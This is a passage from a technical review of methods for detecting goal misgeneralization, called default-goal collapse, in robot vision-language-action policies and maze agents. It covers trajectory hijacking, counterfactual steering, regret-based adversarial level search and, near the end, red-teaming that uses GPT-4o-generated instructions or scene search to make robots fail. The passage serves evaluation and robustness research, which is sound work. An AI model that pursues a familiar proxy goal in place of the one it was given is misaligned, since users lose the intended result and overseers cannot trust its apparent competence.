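In the CALVIN test, the robot could not have been following an earlier instruction, because there was none. The policy saw an arm already close to one object and a request for another. *DeRail* found the same problem in the kitchen when it started the arm from 42 positions near the demonstration paths of a few tasks and asked for each of the ten tasks. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 25.5% of these episodes, pi-0 in 30.2% and pi-0.5 in 74.0%. The arm's position is therefore enough to cause failures, probably because demonstrations teach the policy to grasp whatever the gripper has reached, as *GE-Act 2.0* also suggests.

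A masking experiment supports this explanation. The researchers let OpenVLA-OFT approach a bowl and then told it to "remain still". It lifted the bowl in all 20 episodes, and in 17 of 20 when they hid everything in its camera images except the robot and the bowl. When they hid or froze the view of the robot instead, it never lifted the bowl. The sight of the gripper near the bowl apparently prompted the lift, though this result covers one task and one policy.

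### Finding the task that pulls the arm away

*DeRail* calls the failure *trajectory hijacking*. The term covers both completing a wrong task and drifting partly towards one. To find out which task might be responsible, the researchers collect all the gripper positions from the demonstrations of each task i and calculate

dᵢ(p) = the average distance from the current gripper position p to its K nearest positions in that collection,

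usually with K = 30. A small dᵢ means that the arm is where demonstrations of task i often go. Any task other than the requested one counts as a possible source of interference if its distance is below a threshold.

The measure can reveal drift even when the agent completes no task. In another version of the "remain still" experiment, the researchers raised the arm's starting position by 5 or 10 cm. OpenVLA-OFT never lifted the bowl, but in all 40 episodes the arm ended closer to the demonstrations of turning on the stove than to those of any other task, although it had not started closest to them. Counting lifted bowls would have missed this drift. Xie and Alanwar found that the same type of policy defaults to a task at the stove when its instruction is blank.

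The distance to a path doesn't show which way the arm is moving, so an arm leaving the bowl looks the same as one approaching it. It also can't distinguish between tasks that involve approaching the same object. When an arm in the kitchen was near the bowl, the method flagged both putting the bowl on the cabinet and putting the cream cheese in the bowl. An evaluator can use the distance to narrow the list of candidate goals, then use the change in distance over several steps to infer which one the arm is approaching.

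### Wrong tasks completed and partial drift

*DeRail* also counted how often the robot completed the familiar tasks that might be pulling its arm away. This count used 960 further CALVIN episodes per policy, in which the robot carried out the first instruction itself before the change.

| Policy | Share of failures in which the robot completed a wrong task | The same share after the latest changes |
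|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 17.5% | 22.6% |
| pi-0 | 17.0% | 31.4% |
| pi-0.5 | 14.6% | 16.7% |
| FastWAM | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| LingBot-VA | 3.1% | 0.0% |

Even the first three policies completed no task in more than four fifths of their failures. This looks more like inability than default-goal collapse, judging by the scores in the goal-confusion matrix.

A low share doesn't rule out partial drift, however, because the arm completes a wrong task only if it reaches the wrong object, grasps it and lifts it. If the new instruction pulls the arm one way and the familiar path another, the arm can end up between the two objects and complete neither task. *DeRail* shows a physical robot arm that was heading for a red block when the request changed to a blue one. The arm turned, but not far enough, and closed its gripper on air. That episode counts as a failure with no wrong task completed, just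 like one in which the arm freezes.

The low share doesn't show that drift explains the other failures either. *DeRail* illustrates partial drift with selected episodes but doesn't count how often it occurs. Counting it would mean measuring the distances to the old, new and remaining tasks' demonstrations at each step after the change, in every failed episode. Those episodes would also need to be compared with episodes from the same states in which the request didn't change. The CALVIN test includes 80 such states at each stage, but the reported success rates leave them out.

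### Steering the arm away from familiar paths

Better evidence that other tasks interfere comes from *DeRail*'s remedy, *Counterfactual Action Steering*, which needs no further training. At each decision, it asks the policy what it would do under the requested instruction and under the instruction for each nearby task h. It then exaggerates the difference:

a_final = a_requested + λ Σ (a_requested − a_h) / d_h,

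where each a is a movement, λ sets the overall strength, and d_h is the distance to the demonstrations of task h. The gripper's opening and closing stay as they were.

Suppose a request for the blue block would move the arm 1 cm towards blue and 3 cm towards red, while a request for the red block would move it only 3 cm towards red. The difference is 1 cm towards blue. Adding this difference with a weight λ / d_h of 0.6 gives a final movement of 1.6 cm towards blue and 3 cm towards red. The policy's response to the new word was too weak, and the correction strengthens it without adding to the 3 cm movement towards red that both instructions produce.

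Steering improved success for all five policies at every stage of both tests. At the middle stage in CALVIN, it raised pi-0's success rate from 6.7% to 45.4% and pi-0.5's from 5.8% to 54.6%. The gains in the kitchen were smaller, with pi-0.5 rising from 34.4% to 44.4% at step 25. On the physical robot, pi-0 picked up the newly requested block in 22 of 80 trials without steering and 52 of 80 with it.

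The policy's weights didn't change, so many of the original failures can't have come from a complete lack of skill at the new task. Larger movements don't explain the gain, because simply scaling up the requested movement lowered pi-0's success in CALVIN to 2.9% or less. Reversing the correction lowered it to zero. Steering away from a randomly chosen task raised success to 22.9%, but there were only three other tasks to choose from. In the kitchen, where there were nine, random steering lowered pi-0's success from 30.0% to 25.6%, while the full method raised it to 37.8%. Each kitchen figure comes from 90 episodes, so the differences are uncertain.

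Comparing steered and unsteered episodes is also a way to look for detours in ordinary successes. The researchers started pi-0.5 from the same saved states with and without steering, and kept the 223 pairs in which both attempts succeeded. The robot needed 107.1 steps on average with steering and 123.3 without, which fits with ordinary successes including some drift towards the old task. But steering also made the commanded movements about 16% larger, so the robot may have covered the same distance in fewer steps. Measuring the gripper's path in centimetres would show whether the route became more direct.

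## Telling a fall back to familiar goals from inability

Knowing where an agent went does not explain why it failed. When Fang and colleagues asked pi-0.5, running on a real robot, for a can of Pringles, it reached for the can in 8 of 10 trials but lifted it in only 2. When they asked for the left-hand one of three white cups, it reached for that cup only twice. Practice at gripping might help it lift the can but would do little to help it reach for the correct cup.

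### Three explanations and what each predicts

Suppose a robot has learned to fetch the bowl from a table, and it fails when someone asks for the whisk. There are three broad explanations:

- *Misunderstanding*: the robot cannot connect the request to the right object, perhaps because it never learned the word.
- *Lack of control*: the robot has registered which object the user wants, but something else, such as the look of the table, decides where the arm goes.
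- *Lack of skill*: the request does steer the arm to the whisk, but the robot cannot pick it up.

| Test | Misunderstanding | Lack of control | Lack of skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request the whisk with the bowl present | Goes to the bowl or to any other object | Goes mostly to the bowl | Goes to the whisk and fails |
| Remove the bowl | Takes the whisk about as often as chance | Goes to the whisk | Goes to the whisk and fails |
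| Describe the whisk in familiar words | Improves | Changes little | Changes little |
| Start the gripper at the whisk | Can lift it | Can lift it | Still fails |

With the bowl present, misunderstanding and lack of control can look identical because both can produce default-goal collapse. A robot can also have both problems. One that heads for the bowl out of habit may also be unable to lift a whisk, and nobody will notice until it stops heading for the bowl.

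### Checking whether the agent has the skill

An evaluator can test for inability by requesting a familiar goal that requires the same movement to the same place. For example, the evaluator can put the bowl where the whisk stood and ask for the bowl. If the robot succeeds, it can reach that place, but a whisk may still need a different grip. Objects of the same shape, such as the drinks that Fang and colleagues used, remove that difference. pi-0.5 lifted the familiar Coke in 8 of 10 trials. It reached for the Sprite in all 10 trials and lifted it in 6. An unfamiliar shape can't explain the four failures with the Sprite, and with so few trials, the difference between 8 and 6 may be due to chance.

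An evaluator can also start the gripper just above the requested object. If the robot then lifts the object, it is able to grasp it, but it may not be following the request, because *DeRail* found that an arm already near an object tends to grasp it whatever the instruction. The evaluator should repeat the run from the same start with a request for the familiar object, to see how often the arm takes the nearby one anyway.

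Shah and colleagues count an agent as capable if a little tuning brings out the skill, and Fang and colleagues' training experiment can serve as such a test. pi-0.5 succeeded in 0 of 10 trials with no demonstrations of putting the cup in the basket, 2 with one demonstration and 8 with two, so it probably had most of the skill already. For the right-hand cup, it succeeded in 0, 3 and 2 trials after the same numbers of demonstrations. After one demonstration, it lifted the right-hand cup all three times it reached for it and took the middle cup in the other seven trials. Tuning can therefore fail to reveal a skill because the robot still reaches for its old target out of habit, and the resulting low scores can look like slow learning.

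Fang and colleagues also steered pi-0.5 much as *DeRail* did, but away from the movements of a policy that saw only the images. Steering raised success with the basket from 2 of 10 trials to 6, and with the Pringles from 2 to 4. The robot had attempted the right task in all ten unsteered basket trials, so its eight failures looked like plain inability. The improvement suggests that the familiar task was also interfering with its movements, though ten trials are too few to rule out chance.

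Success under steering is good evidence that the agent has the skill, as it was in *DeRail*. Failure is weaker evidence that the agent lacks it, because steering too strongly makes the movements less accurate.

### Comparing the agent with a random one and a trained one

A 12% success rate on a held-out goal should be compared with the rates of a random agent and an agent trained on that goal. If the random agent reaches the goal 10% of the time, 12% is almost no evidence of ability. If the trained agent reaches it only 15% of the time, the goal is so hard that the evaluator learns little from a failure. If the trained agent reaches it 80% of the time, the goal is achievable, and the evaluator can start to investigate whether the tested agent lacked the skill or pursued something else.

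Shah and colleagues made both comparisons in a small grid world. The agent earns a point for each apple, loses a point when a monster catches it, and can pick up shields. A shield destroys one monster but earns no points, so a good agent collects shields while monsters are present and then collects apples. One agent trained on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present. Two others trained on episodes of 100 and 200 steps, respectively. They then ran all three, along with a random agent, in 100 episodes of 200 steps.

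Once the monsters were gone, the two agents with longer training episodes picked up shields at about the random agent's rate. The 25-step agent kept collecting them at a higher rate, and it got fewer apples than the 200-step agent. Its shield count suggests that it wasn't bad at collecting things, and the 200-step agent's score shows that more apples were available. The 25-step agent still ate some apples, and Shah and colleagues place its goal somewhere between the intended one and a constant preference for shields.

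In an appendix, Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask whether their maze agents scored badly in conflict levels, where the true goal and the proxy goal disagree, because they lacked skill. They checked this by also scoring the agents on the proxy goal, which was the agents' default. The agents earned high returns in levels where the two goals agree. In conflict levels, they earned low returns for the true goal but high returns for the proxy goal, although they had never trained on the proxy reward.

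In the clearest of the researchers' games, the episode ended when the mouse reached either a piece of cheese or a dish. A mouse that earned the dish's reward had found its way through the maze to the wrong object. The keys and chests game had no simple proxy reward, so the researchers reported the average number of keys the mouse was carrying. Test levels had at most three chests within reach, so a mouse with more than three keys was probably collecting them for their own sake.

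Some test levels were impossible, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues used the scores of agents trained only on conflict levels as the best score to expect. Such reference agents can also be unable to do some tasks well. In keys and chests, they did not reach the other agents' high returns in ordinary levels, which have few keys and many chests, because they had never trained on such levels.

In a maze, a high proxy return is good evidence that the agent is able to reach the true goal, because walking to a dish takes the same abilities as walking to cheese. The evidence is weaker for a robot arm, because a different object may need a different grip.

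### Taking the familiar object away

If a familiar object draws the arm away from the requested one, the arm should do better when the familiar object is removed. Fang and colleagues tested this on CF-Spatial, the LIBERO-CF suite whose instructions target background objects. They removed the object used in each scene's original task and kept the new instructions the same. The table gives percentages of episodes.

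| Policy | Touched requested object, familiar object present | Familiar object removed | Completed requested task, familiar object present | Familiar object removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 6.8 | 31.9 | 1.1 | 14.4 |
| pi-0 | 70.9 | 92.7 | 34.4 | 51.1 |
| pi-0.5 | 39.3 | 68.5 | 24.4 | 54.4 |
| Average | 39.0 | 64.4 | 20.0 | 40.0 |

The policies received no further training, yet their average success rate doubled. A complete lack of skill therefore can't explain the failures that disappeared.

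On average, 60% of episodes still failed, and the policies failed in different ways. pi-0 didn't touch the requested object in only 7.3% of episodes, but in 41.6% it touched the object without completing the task. This looks like a lack of skill, perhaps because the background objects need grips that pi-0 never practised. OpenVLA-OFT didn't touch the requested object in 68.1% of episodes. It may have gone to where the familiar object used to stand, as the robot in *LIBERO-PRO* did when it closed its gripper on air, or it may have misunderstood the request. Contact rates alone can't distinguish these explanations. pi-0.5 didn't touch the requested object in 31.5% of episodes and touched it without success in 14.1%.

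One objection is that removing an object also simplifies the scene, leaving the robot fewer objects to choose between and fewer to bump into. A policy that picks at random among four objects touches the requested one 25% of the time, and 33% of the time after one of the others is removed. OpenVLA-OFT's 31.9% may therefore be no better than guessing, depending on how many objects remained, but guessing is unlikely to explain pi-0's 92.7%.

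Removing the familiar object also seems to have made the task easier after contact. Assuming every success involved touching the target object, pi-0.5 completed the task in 62% of the episodes with contact when the familiar object was present, and in 79% when it was absent. This could be because the arm had a clearer path, or because it was less likely to touch the target and then leave for the familiar object.

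Fang and colleagues compared the full scene only with one that lacked the familiar object. To test whether the improvement came from simplifying the scene, an evaluator could instead remove an uninvolved object, or replace the familiar object with an unfamiliar one of the same size. If contact with the requested object then stayed near 39%, simplification would not be the main cause. The evaluator should also run the reduced scene with a blank instruction and with requests for each remaining object, to find out whether the arm follows the instruction or takes whatever is left.

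### From outcomes to a verdict

The table below combines these controls. "Skill checks" are the tests that start the agent close to the requested object and those that ask for a familiar object at the same place.

| Familiar object present | Familiar object removed | Skill checks | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the familiar object | Completes the requested task | Passes both | Default-goal collapse, with the skill available |
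| Goes to the familiar object | Goes to the requested object and fails | Fails the close start | Default-goal collapse and inability |
| Goes to the familiar object | Goes to its old place or takes any object | Passes both | Default-goal collapse, from misunderstanding or lack of control |
| Goes to the requested object and fails | The same | Fails only the close start | Inability with this object |
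| Goes to the requested object and fails | The same | Fails with the familiar object too | Inability at this place |
| Goes to some other object | The same | Passes both | Wrong choice without collapse, probably misunderstanding |
| Goes to the familiar object in some episodes and the requested one in others | Goes mostly to the requested object | Passes both | Partial collapse; report both shares |
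| Pursues no recognizable goal | The same | Any result | No verdict, because the scene or the request may have confused the agent |

When an agent goes to the old place or takes just any object, describing the requested object in familiar words can help show whether the agent misunderstood the request or couldn't control the arm well enough to carry it out. If the arm then goes to the requested object, the agent probably didn't understand the new words.

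Real results rarely match a single row. Fang and colleagues reported what pi-0.5 attempted in each set of ten trials on the real robot. They didn't run a removal test in those trials, so the conclusions below are provisional.

| Request | Attempted requested task (completed) | Attempted familiar task | Attempted something else | Closest verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-hand cup | 2 (1) | 8 | 0 | Default-goal collapse |
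| Mustard | 6 (3) | 3 | 1 | Partial collapse, with some inability |
| Pringles | 8 (2) | 0 | 2 | Mainly inability |
| Cup in the basket | 10 (2) | 0 | 0 | Inability, though steering may have helped |
| Rubik's cube | 6 (5) | 1 | 3 | Wrong choice, mostly without collapse |

Fang and colleagues count four of the five failures with the Rubik's cube as counterfactual failures. The robot went for the cup it had trained on in only one of the four. In the other three it picked up a basketball, which was as new to its fine-tuning as the cube.

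### Correct intentions and failed movements

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report what looks like the opposite result in *From Intention to Execution*. They built INT-ACT, a set of 50 simulated robot tasks, most of which involve putting one object on another. They report that most policies built on vision-language models have the correct intention in 80 to 100% of episodes but complete far fewer tasks. On this account, the robots fail because they lack the skill to do the task, not because they have the wrong goal.

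The table shows correct intention, then success, as percentages. One version of pi-0 started from a model already trained on robot data, and the other from PaliGemma alone. Both were then trained on BridgeV2, a large collection of robot recordings. "New" means absent from BridgeV2.

| Tasks | pi-0, robot pretraining | pi-0, PaliGemma only | Magma | SpatialVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.0 / 47.6 | 100 / 68.1 | 96.5 / 29.2 | 100 / 39.6 |
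| New object to pick up | 93.8 / 49.3 | 91.3 / 66.3 | 96.5 / 24.7 | 100 / 29.2 |
| New object and new destination | 84.7 / 21.5 | 91.3 / 75.7 | 94.1 / 23.3 | 17.7 / 3.1 |
| Extra objects in the scene | 82.9 / 25.2 | 84.7 / 25.2 | 83.6 / 18.3 | 61.8 / 18.7 |
| Indirect description | 89.5 / 26.4 | 93.7 / 41.3 | 87.1 / 17.5 | 90.5 / 23.2 |
| Indirect description and extra objects | 38.9 / 10.6 | 55.0 / 14.7 | 55.6 / 13.1 | 50.8 / 7.5 |

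The gap between intention and success is wide even on the original tasks. With robot pretraining, pi-0 succeeded about as often when the objects to pick up were new as it did on those tasks. Much of the gap therefore comes from generally poor execution rather than from the held-out goals.

High intention scores are also easier to get here than in a goal swap. The original scenes contain only the object to pick up and the object to put it on, so a policy that ignored the instruction and did the one sensible thing would get full marks. The scoring is also lenient: like RoboFollow's Intent Score, it gives credit for approaching the right object, but the gripper only has to come near that object at some moment, even on its way to another.

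The rate of correct intention fell to between 38.9% and 55.6% when there were distracting objects and the instruction described the target indirectly. Fang, Zhang and colleagues also counted attempts on the wrong object in two case studies. In the first, they asked for a rabbit's favourite vegetable and placed a toy bunny beside the carrot. Wrong attempts rose sharply, especially for pi-0 with robot pretraining. In the second, an orange lay near the orange juice, and wrong attempts were common for every model. The bunny and the orange were not defaults from training, so these errors look more like misunderstanding than falling back on a default goal.

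The two lines of research report more similar behaviour than their conclusions suggest. INT-ACT mostly tests models in scenes without a strong rival goal, whereas goal-swap tests include one. When the LIBERO-CF researchers removed the rival, pi-0 touched the requested object in 92.7% of episodes and completed the task in 51.1%, much like its results in INT-ACT. Goal swaps in INT-ACT's more crowded scenes would be a fairer comparison, since the model would then need the instruction to choose between several feasible targets.

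INT-ACT also shows that skill can depend on how a request is worded. Fang, Zhang and colleagues trained another pi-0 model on paraphrased instructions and then tested it with unusual verbs. Its rate of correct intention stayed at 98.6%, but its success rate fell from 56.6% to 45.1%. New wording can evidently make a movement fail without changing its target, so a skill check with a familiar request may overstate what the agent can do under a new one.

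Tests of whether the underlying model understands the task have given mixed results. Fang, Zhang and colleagues questioned PaliGemma about the instructions and objects and found considerable understanding, but in RoboFollow's test PaliGemma answered only one question in 20. The questions differed, so an evaluator should question the model about the exact request and scene used in the robot test.

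### Looking for the request inside the network

Jiang and colleagues' robots mostly kept taking the original object after a goal swap. The researchers looked for the request at several stages between the instruction and the movement. They first measured how corrupted instructions affect success at the original task. Each cell gives the success rate in per cent with the original instruction, random nouns and a random sentence, in that order.

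| Policy | LIBERO-Object | LIBERO-Goal |
|---|---|---|
| pi-0.5 | 98.2 / 96.6 / 64.9 | 98.0 / 81.5 / 11.7 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 98.5 / 94.4 / 52.8 | 97.5 / 75.2 / 4.0 |
| FastWAM | 100.0 / 92.6 / 87.0 | 97.0 / 49.0 / 4.8 |
| LingBot-VA | 99.6 / 83.4 / 49.2 | 97.2 / 61.4 / 12.0 |

The instruction clearly affects all four policies. Jiang and colleagues converted the networks' intermediate states into provisional movements, layer by layer, and compared the movements under changed instructions with those under the original. Naming an absent object changed the movements least, naming another object in the scene changed them more, and a random sentence changed them most. These differences show that the wording affects the part of the network that produces actions, but not whether the movement shifted towards the requested object.

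Jiang and colleagues next used *probes*, simple classifiers trained to read a piece of information from a network's internal state. They requested six objects in each of ten LIBERO-Object scenes, for 60 combinations of scene and request. For pi-0.5 and GR00T N1.7, they averaged the internal states over the words of the instruction and trained a linear probe to identify the requested object. The probe was almost always right on held-out examples, both before and after the policies were fine-tuned.

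This rules out one kind of misunderstanding, in which the network doesn't retain the object's name. It doesn't show that the network connected the name to the object on the table. All the instructions followed one template and differed only in the object's name, and the probe read the network's states at the words of that name. The probe would therefore succeed even if the network had retained only the word "ketchup".

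Even information about the right object need not affect the action. Imagine a network with two internal numbers. The number s is +1 in a scene where the robot always took the milk and −1 in a scene where it always took the ketchup. The number t is +1 if the request names the milk and −1 if it names the ketchup. The arm goes to the milk if

s + 0.2t > 0

and to the ketchup if the sum is below zero. In the milk scene, a request for the ketchup gives 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and the arm takes the milk. A probe could read t perfectly. Changing the request even changes the sum, from 1.2 to 0.8, but not the choice. If removing the milk brought s down to 0, the sum would be −0.2 and the arm would go to the ketchup.

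Jiang and colleagues looked for such a weak influence by estimating how much each input contributes to the action through the network's attention, the mechanism that lets one part of the network draw on others. In pi-0.5, the instruction's share was 25.6 to 27.9% on LIBERO, 9.7% on the real robot and about 1.7% on RoboTwin 2.0. But a small share does not prove weak control. On RoboTwin's standard scenes, a random sentence lowered pi-0.5's success from 72.8% to 48.9%, a large drop given the instruction's estimated share of about 1.7%.

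Jiang and colleagues also show an example in which the request changed from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, but the attention from the target's name stayed on the tomato sauce, which the robot then grasped. Before fine-tuning, pi-0.5's internal states for different instructions grouped mainly by the requested object, while afterwards the states in the middle layers grouped mainly by scene. Both findings fit lack of control, but Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't establish a cause. A causal test would change the internal state directly, for example by copying the state for "milk" into a run that requests the ketchup, and check whether the arm changes course.

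The removal experiment is in some ways better evidence that a policy understood the request, because it measures what the arm did. After the familiar object was removed, pi-0.5, one of the two policies in the probe study, touched the requested object in 68.5% of CF-Spatial episodes. Unless the reduced scenes contained almost nothing else to touch, the policy must often have connected the words to the object.

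## Searching automatically for goals and environments that expose the failure

In all the tests so far, an evaluator chooses the scene and the request, and guesses which goal the agent is likely to fall back on. Li and colleagues guessed correctly in their test with three blocks, but nobody could have guessed from the training data that OpenVLA-OFT favours the stove in the LIBERO-Goal kitchen. If the guess is wrong, the scene may contain nothing that draws the agent away from the request, so success there is weak evidence that the agent is pursuing the goal it was given. A program can try thousands of scenes and requests, including ones that no evaluator would think of.

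### The search loop

Most automatic searches follow the same steps:

1. Propose an environment and a request.
2. Check that the request is achievable there.
3. Run the agent several times.
4. Score the episodes, giving higher scores to worse failures.
5. Keep the highest scorers.
6. Make small edits to them, such as moving an object or changing the request, and return to step 2.

A search that keeps only the highest scorers can fill up with near copies of one failure. *Quality-diversity* methods prevent this by sorting environments into cells according to chosen features, such as the distance between two objects. One of them, MAP-Elites, keeps a new environment only if its cell is empty or it scores higher than the one already there. The evaluator ends up with a collection of different failures. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues,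 2024) applied this kind of search to agents that had finished training. According to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a thesis that includes this work, the search revealed significant tactical weaknesses in TiZero, an agent thought to have mastered simulated eleven-a-side football.

### What the search should score

The simplest rule is to look for low success, but impossible tasks then get the highest scores. *Regret* corrects for this by comparing the agent with the best possible performance:

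regret = best achievable return − the agent's return,

where both returns are for the requested goal. An impossible task has a best return of zero, so its regret is zero too.

Regret still doesn't distinguish an agent that gets lost from one that competently pursues another goal. To target default-goal collapse, the evaluator can multiply regret by the agent's return on the default goal:

collapse score = regret on the requested goal × return on the default goal.

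Suppose a mouse that tends to run to the corner has to find cheese in four mazes. The mouse earns at most 1 for reaching a goal, and less the longer it takes. The numbers are invented averages over many runs.

| Maze | Best return for cheese | Mouse's return for cheese | Mouse's return for corner | Low success (1 − return) | Regret | Collapse score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: walls enclose the cheese | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
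| B: the mouse gets stuck among strange walls | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.04 |
| C: the cheese is far from the corner | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| D: the cheese is in the corner | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

Ranking the mazes by low success puts A first, where no mouse could get the cheese. Ranking by regret puts B first, where the mouse lacks the skill to get around. Ranking by the collapse score puts C first, the only maze in which the mouse competently does the wrong thing. If the collapse score added its two quantities instead of multiplying them, A and D would each score 0.80, although neither shows a collapse.

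The collapse score needs a default goal, but the evaluator doesn't have to guess which one. They can calculate the agent's return for every familiar goal in the scene except the requested one, and use the highest return. The search can then find a default that nobody predicted, as long as it is on the list of familiar goals. The studies below score only the requested goal during their searches, so their results don't show how well this rule works in practice.

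Abdel Sadek and colleagues found direct evidence against searching for low returns. They tested it in a maze game where about 18% of ordinary levels were unsolvable because walls cut off the cheese. For most of the training mixtures they tried, about 80% of the levels the search kept were unsolvable. Agents trained on those levels did badly even in ordinary mazes, probably because they hardly ever received a reward.

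### A search that chose training levels

In their main experiments, Abdel Sadek and colleagues searched for levels while the agent was still training. They used an *adversary*, a program that picks the levels on which the agent's regret is currently highest. They built three games on a 13 × 13 grid, where each square had a 25% chance of containing a wall. The last column of the table shows roughly what share of training levels had to be conflict levels before ordinary training produced agents that pursued the true goal.

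| Game | Ordinary level | Conflict level | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | The cheese is in the top left corner | The cheese is anywhere | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | The cheese and the dish are together | The cheese and the dish are apart | 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys and 10 chests | 10 keys and 3 chests | 10% |

Ordinary training drew random levels from a fixed mixture. The researchers varied the share of conflict levels from 0.001% to 10%, and also tried 0% and 100%. At shares lower than those in the table, the agents pursued the wrong goal in conflict levels.

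This happens for much the same reason that an average success rate can hide a collapse. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and conflict levels make up 0.1% of training, an agent that earns nothing in any of them loses at most 0.001 from its average return. Training that stops within 0.001 of the best average can therefore produce an agent that always pursues the wrong goal in those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this argument. They also prove that an agent whose worst-case regret is within a small margin of the minimum will do nearly as well as possible on any mixture of levels. The second proof assumes an adversary that finds the worst levels.

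They tested two adversaries. *Level replay* keeps a list of 4,096 levels with high regret. It sometimes draws new levels from the mixture to see whether they belong on the list, and sometimes trains the agent on levels already there. It can reuse a rare conflict level many times but cannot create one. *Level editing* does the same and also adds copies of listed levels, each with 12 random edits, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting square. In the main experiments, the edits never turned an ordinary level into a conflict level, though they could produce more conflict levels from those already on the list.

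Both adversaries usually picked conflict levels more often than these levels appeared in the mixture. In the corner game, every version of the search prevented the failure when 1% of the mixture was conflict levels, and some versions did so with fewer. Level editing with exact regret was robust in all three games, even at 0.001%. Longer ordinary training was less effective. In the dish game, at the lowest shares of conflict levels, 1,500 million steps of ordinary training did less to prevent the failure than 200 million steps of most of the searches.

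The thresholds in the table depend on the design of the games, so the 1% figure is not a general rule for how many conflict levels an agent needs. In the dish game, the agent's input encoded the dish's position six times and the cheese's position once, which encouraged the agent to go for the dish. When the input encoded each position once, ordinary training was fairly robust even with few conflict levels.

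In a further experiment, the researchers let the edits move the cheese anywhere, or swap the numbers of keys and chests. The search then filled its list with conflict levels even when the training mixture contained none. This is encouraging for testing agents, because a search can find conflicts without an example to start from. Someone still has to decide what the edits may change, though, since edits that only added or removed walls would never move the cheese out of the corner.

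### When the estimate of regret is wrong

The search needs the best achievable return to calculate regret. In the two cheese games, a program can compute that return from the shortest path to the cheese. Keys and chests is harder because the agent can collect things in many orders. Abdel Sadek and colleagues had a program compare 21,600 possible orders for each level.

Few real tasks allow such a calculation, so they also tested an estimate: the highest return the agent had ever achieved on the level minus its current average. This worked in the cheese games but misled the search in keys and chests. Conflict levels there have few chests, so the agent was unlikely to stumble on a high return by chance. Suppose the best possible return is 2.5, the agent currently gets 1.5, and its best attempt so far earned 1.6. The true regret is 1.0, but the estimate is 0.1, so the search drops the level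 in favour of less useful ones. With this estimate, level editing did worse than ordinary training. The estimate also seems to have harmed level editing more than level replay, perhaps because editing was freer to follow the wrong scores.

The same mistake would be worse in a test of a finished agent. If an agent goes to its default goal every time, its best and average returns on the requested goal are both zero, so its estimated regret is also zero, the same as a perfect agent's. An evaluator should therefore estimate the best achievable return with something other than the agent being tested, such as a scripted controller or another agent trained on the requested goal.

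### A map of success by goal position

If only one thing varies, the evaluator can try every value and map the results instead of searching. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did this with the 122 corner-game mazes that differed only in where the cheese was. They coloured each square by the agent's average return when the cheese was there.

Agents trained with more conflict levels or a stronger adversary generally earned high returns over a larger area of the maze. Some maps had blind spots, which were cheese positions where the agent did badly although its training had mostly worked. An evaluator who tested only a handful of positions could easily miss them. The maps are rough, because each shows one training run, and a square where the agent kept failing may represent only four episodes.

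For a robot arm, an evaluator could move the requested object across a grid of positions on the table and map where the arm completes the request and where it completes the default goal. Failing the request at a position is evidence of collapse only if the arm completes the default goal there. If it completes neither, it may be unable to work at that position.

### Searching for rare failures in a finished agent

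The adversaries in these games changed the agent by choosing what it trained on. In a test, the agent stays fixed while the search looks for its failures. A test can reuse the loop, the edits and regret, but it does not improve the agent's behaviour, and the proof about worst-case regret does not apply because it concerns training.

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) searched for failures in agents that had finished training. One agent drove a simulated car and failed if it crashed. Another kept a simulated human body standing and failed if it fell. The standing agent typically fell only about once in 110,000 episodes, which gives a search almost no failures to learn from.

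They got around this by using records from the agents' training, when earlier versions had failed more often. They trained a network on these records to predict the chance of failure from the starting conditions, such as the shape of the track or the body's posture. The search then generated many starting conditions, ran the agent only in the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. The median search took about 5 episodes to find a crash, compared with 1,000 for random testing, and 33 episodes to find a fall, compared with 110,000.

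They also tried repeating the starting conditions in which the standing agent had failed during training. This usually found a failure in about a tenth of the episodes that random testing needed. But one of the five standing agents had learned to cope with all those conditions and still fell in others. An evaluator who retests only known failures could miss these other failures.

The method assumes that earlier versions of the agent fail in similar ways to the final one, which is less plausible for default-goal collapse. An agent early in training may fail because it can barely move, while a later one may fail because it has learned the default goal too well. To address this, an evaluator could train the predictor only on failures in which an earlier version completed a familiar goal that nobody had requested.

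### Searching over instructions and scenes for robots

Karnik, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models*, searched for instructions that make robots fail. *Red teaming* means trying to break a system to find its weaknesses. They gave GPT-4o, a model that handles images and text, a picture of the scene and a short description of the task, and asked it for instructions that would challenge the robot. After running the robot on these instructions, they added the ones it failed to carry out to the next prompt as examples. In each round they generated five sets of instructions and kept the most varied set.

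The main policy tested, 3D-Diffuser, succeeded 90% of the time with the original instructions of the CALVIN benchmark and 53% with the generated ones. On RLBench, another simulated benchmark, its success rate fell from 79% to 3% without any rounds of refinement. OpenVLA picked up a Coke can in 76% of episodes with the original instruction and 30.8% with generated ones.

These results don't show that the robots fell back on other goals. The search varied the wording but not the task, and it measured only whether the robots succeeded. Paraphrasing CALVIN's instructions had already lowered success to 66.9%, so much of the drop came from unfamiliar wording.

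The search also relied on GPT-4o to propose only feasible and accurate instructions. The list of the hardest ones pairs "Start by identifying the drawer and open it fully" with the task of pushing something into the drawer, so a robot that obeyed would have failed the task. Elsewhere Karnik and colleagues describe it as an instruction for opening the drawer, so the list may contain a labelling error. Either way, someone should read the instructions a search returns before counting the failures.

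Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, keep the instruction the same and search over scenes. Their method, Q-DEG, varies 25 numbers that set the positions of objects, the camera, the lighting and the colours. If a change means the instruction no longer fits the scene, for example by moving a bowl away from the plate it should be next to, Q-DEG applies the smallest correction needed to make it fit again. It sorts scenes into cells by the policy's internal state at the start of the episode, to collect scenes that the policy processes differently.

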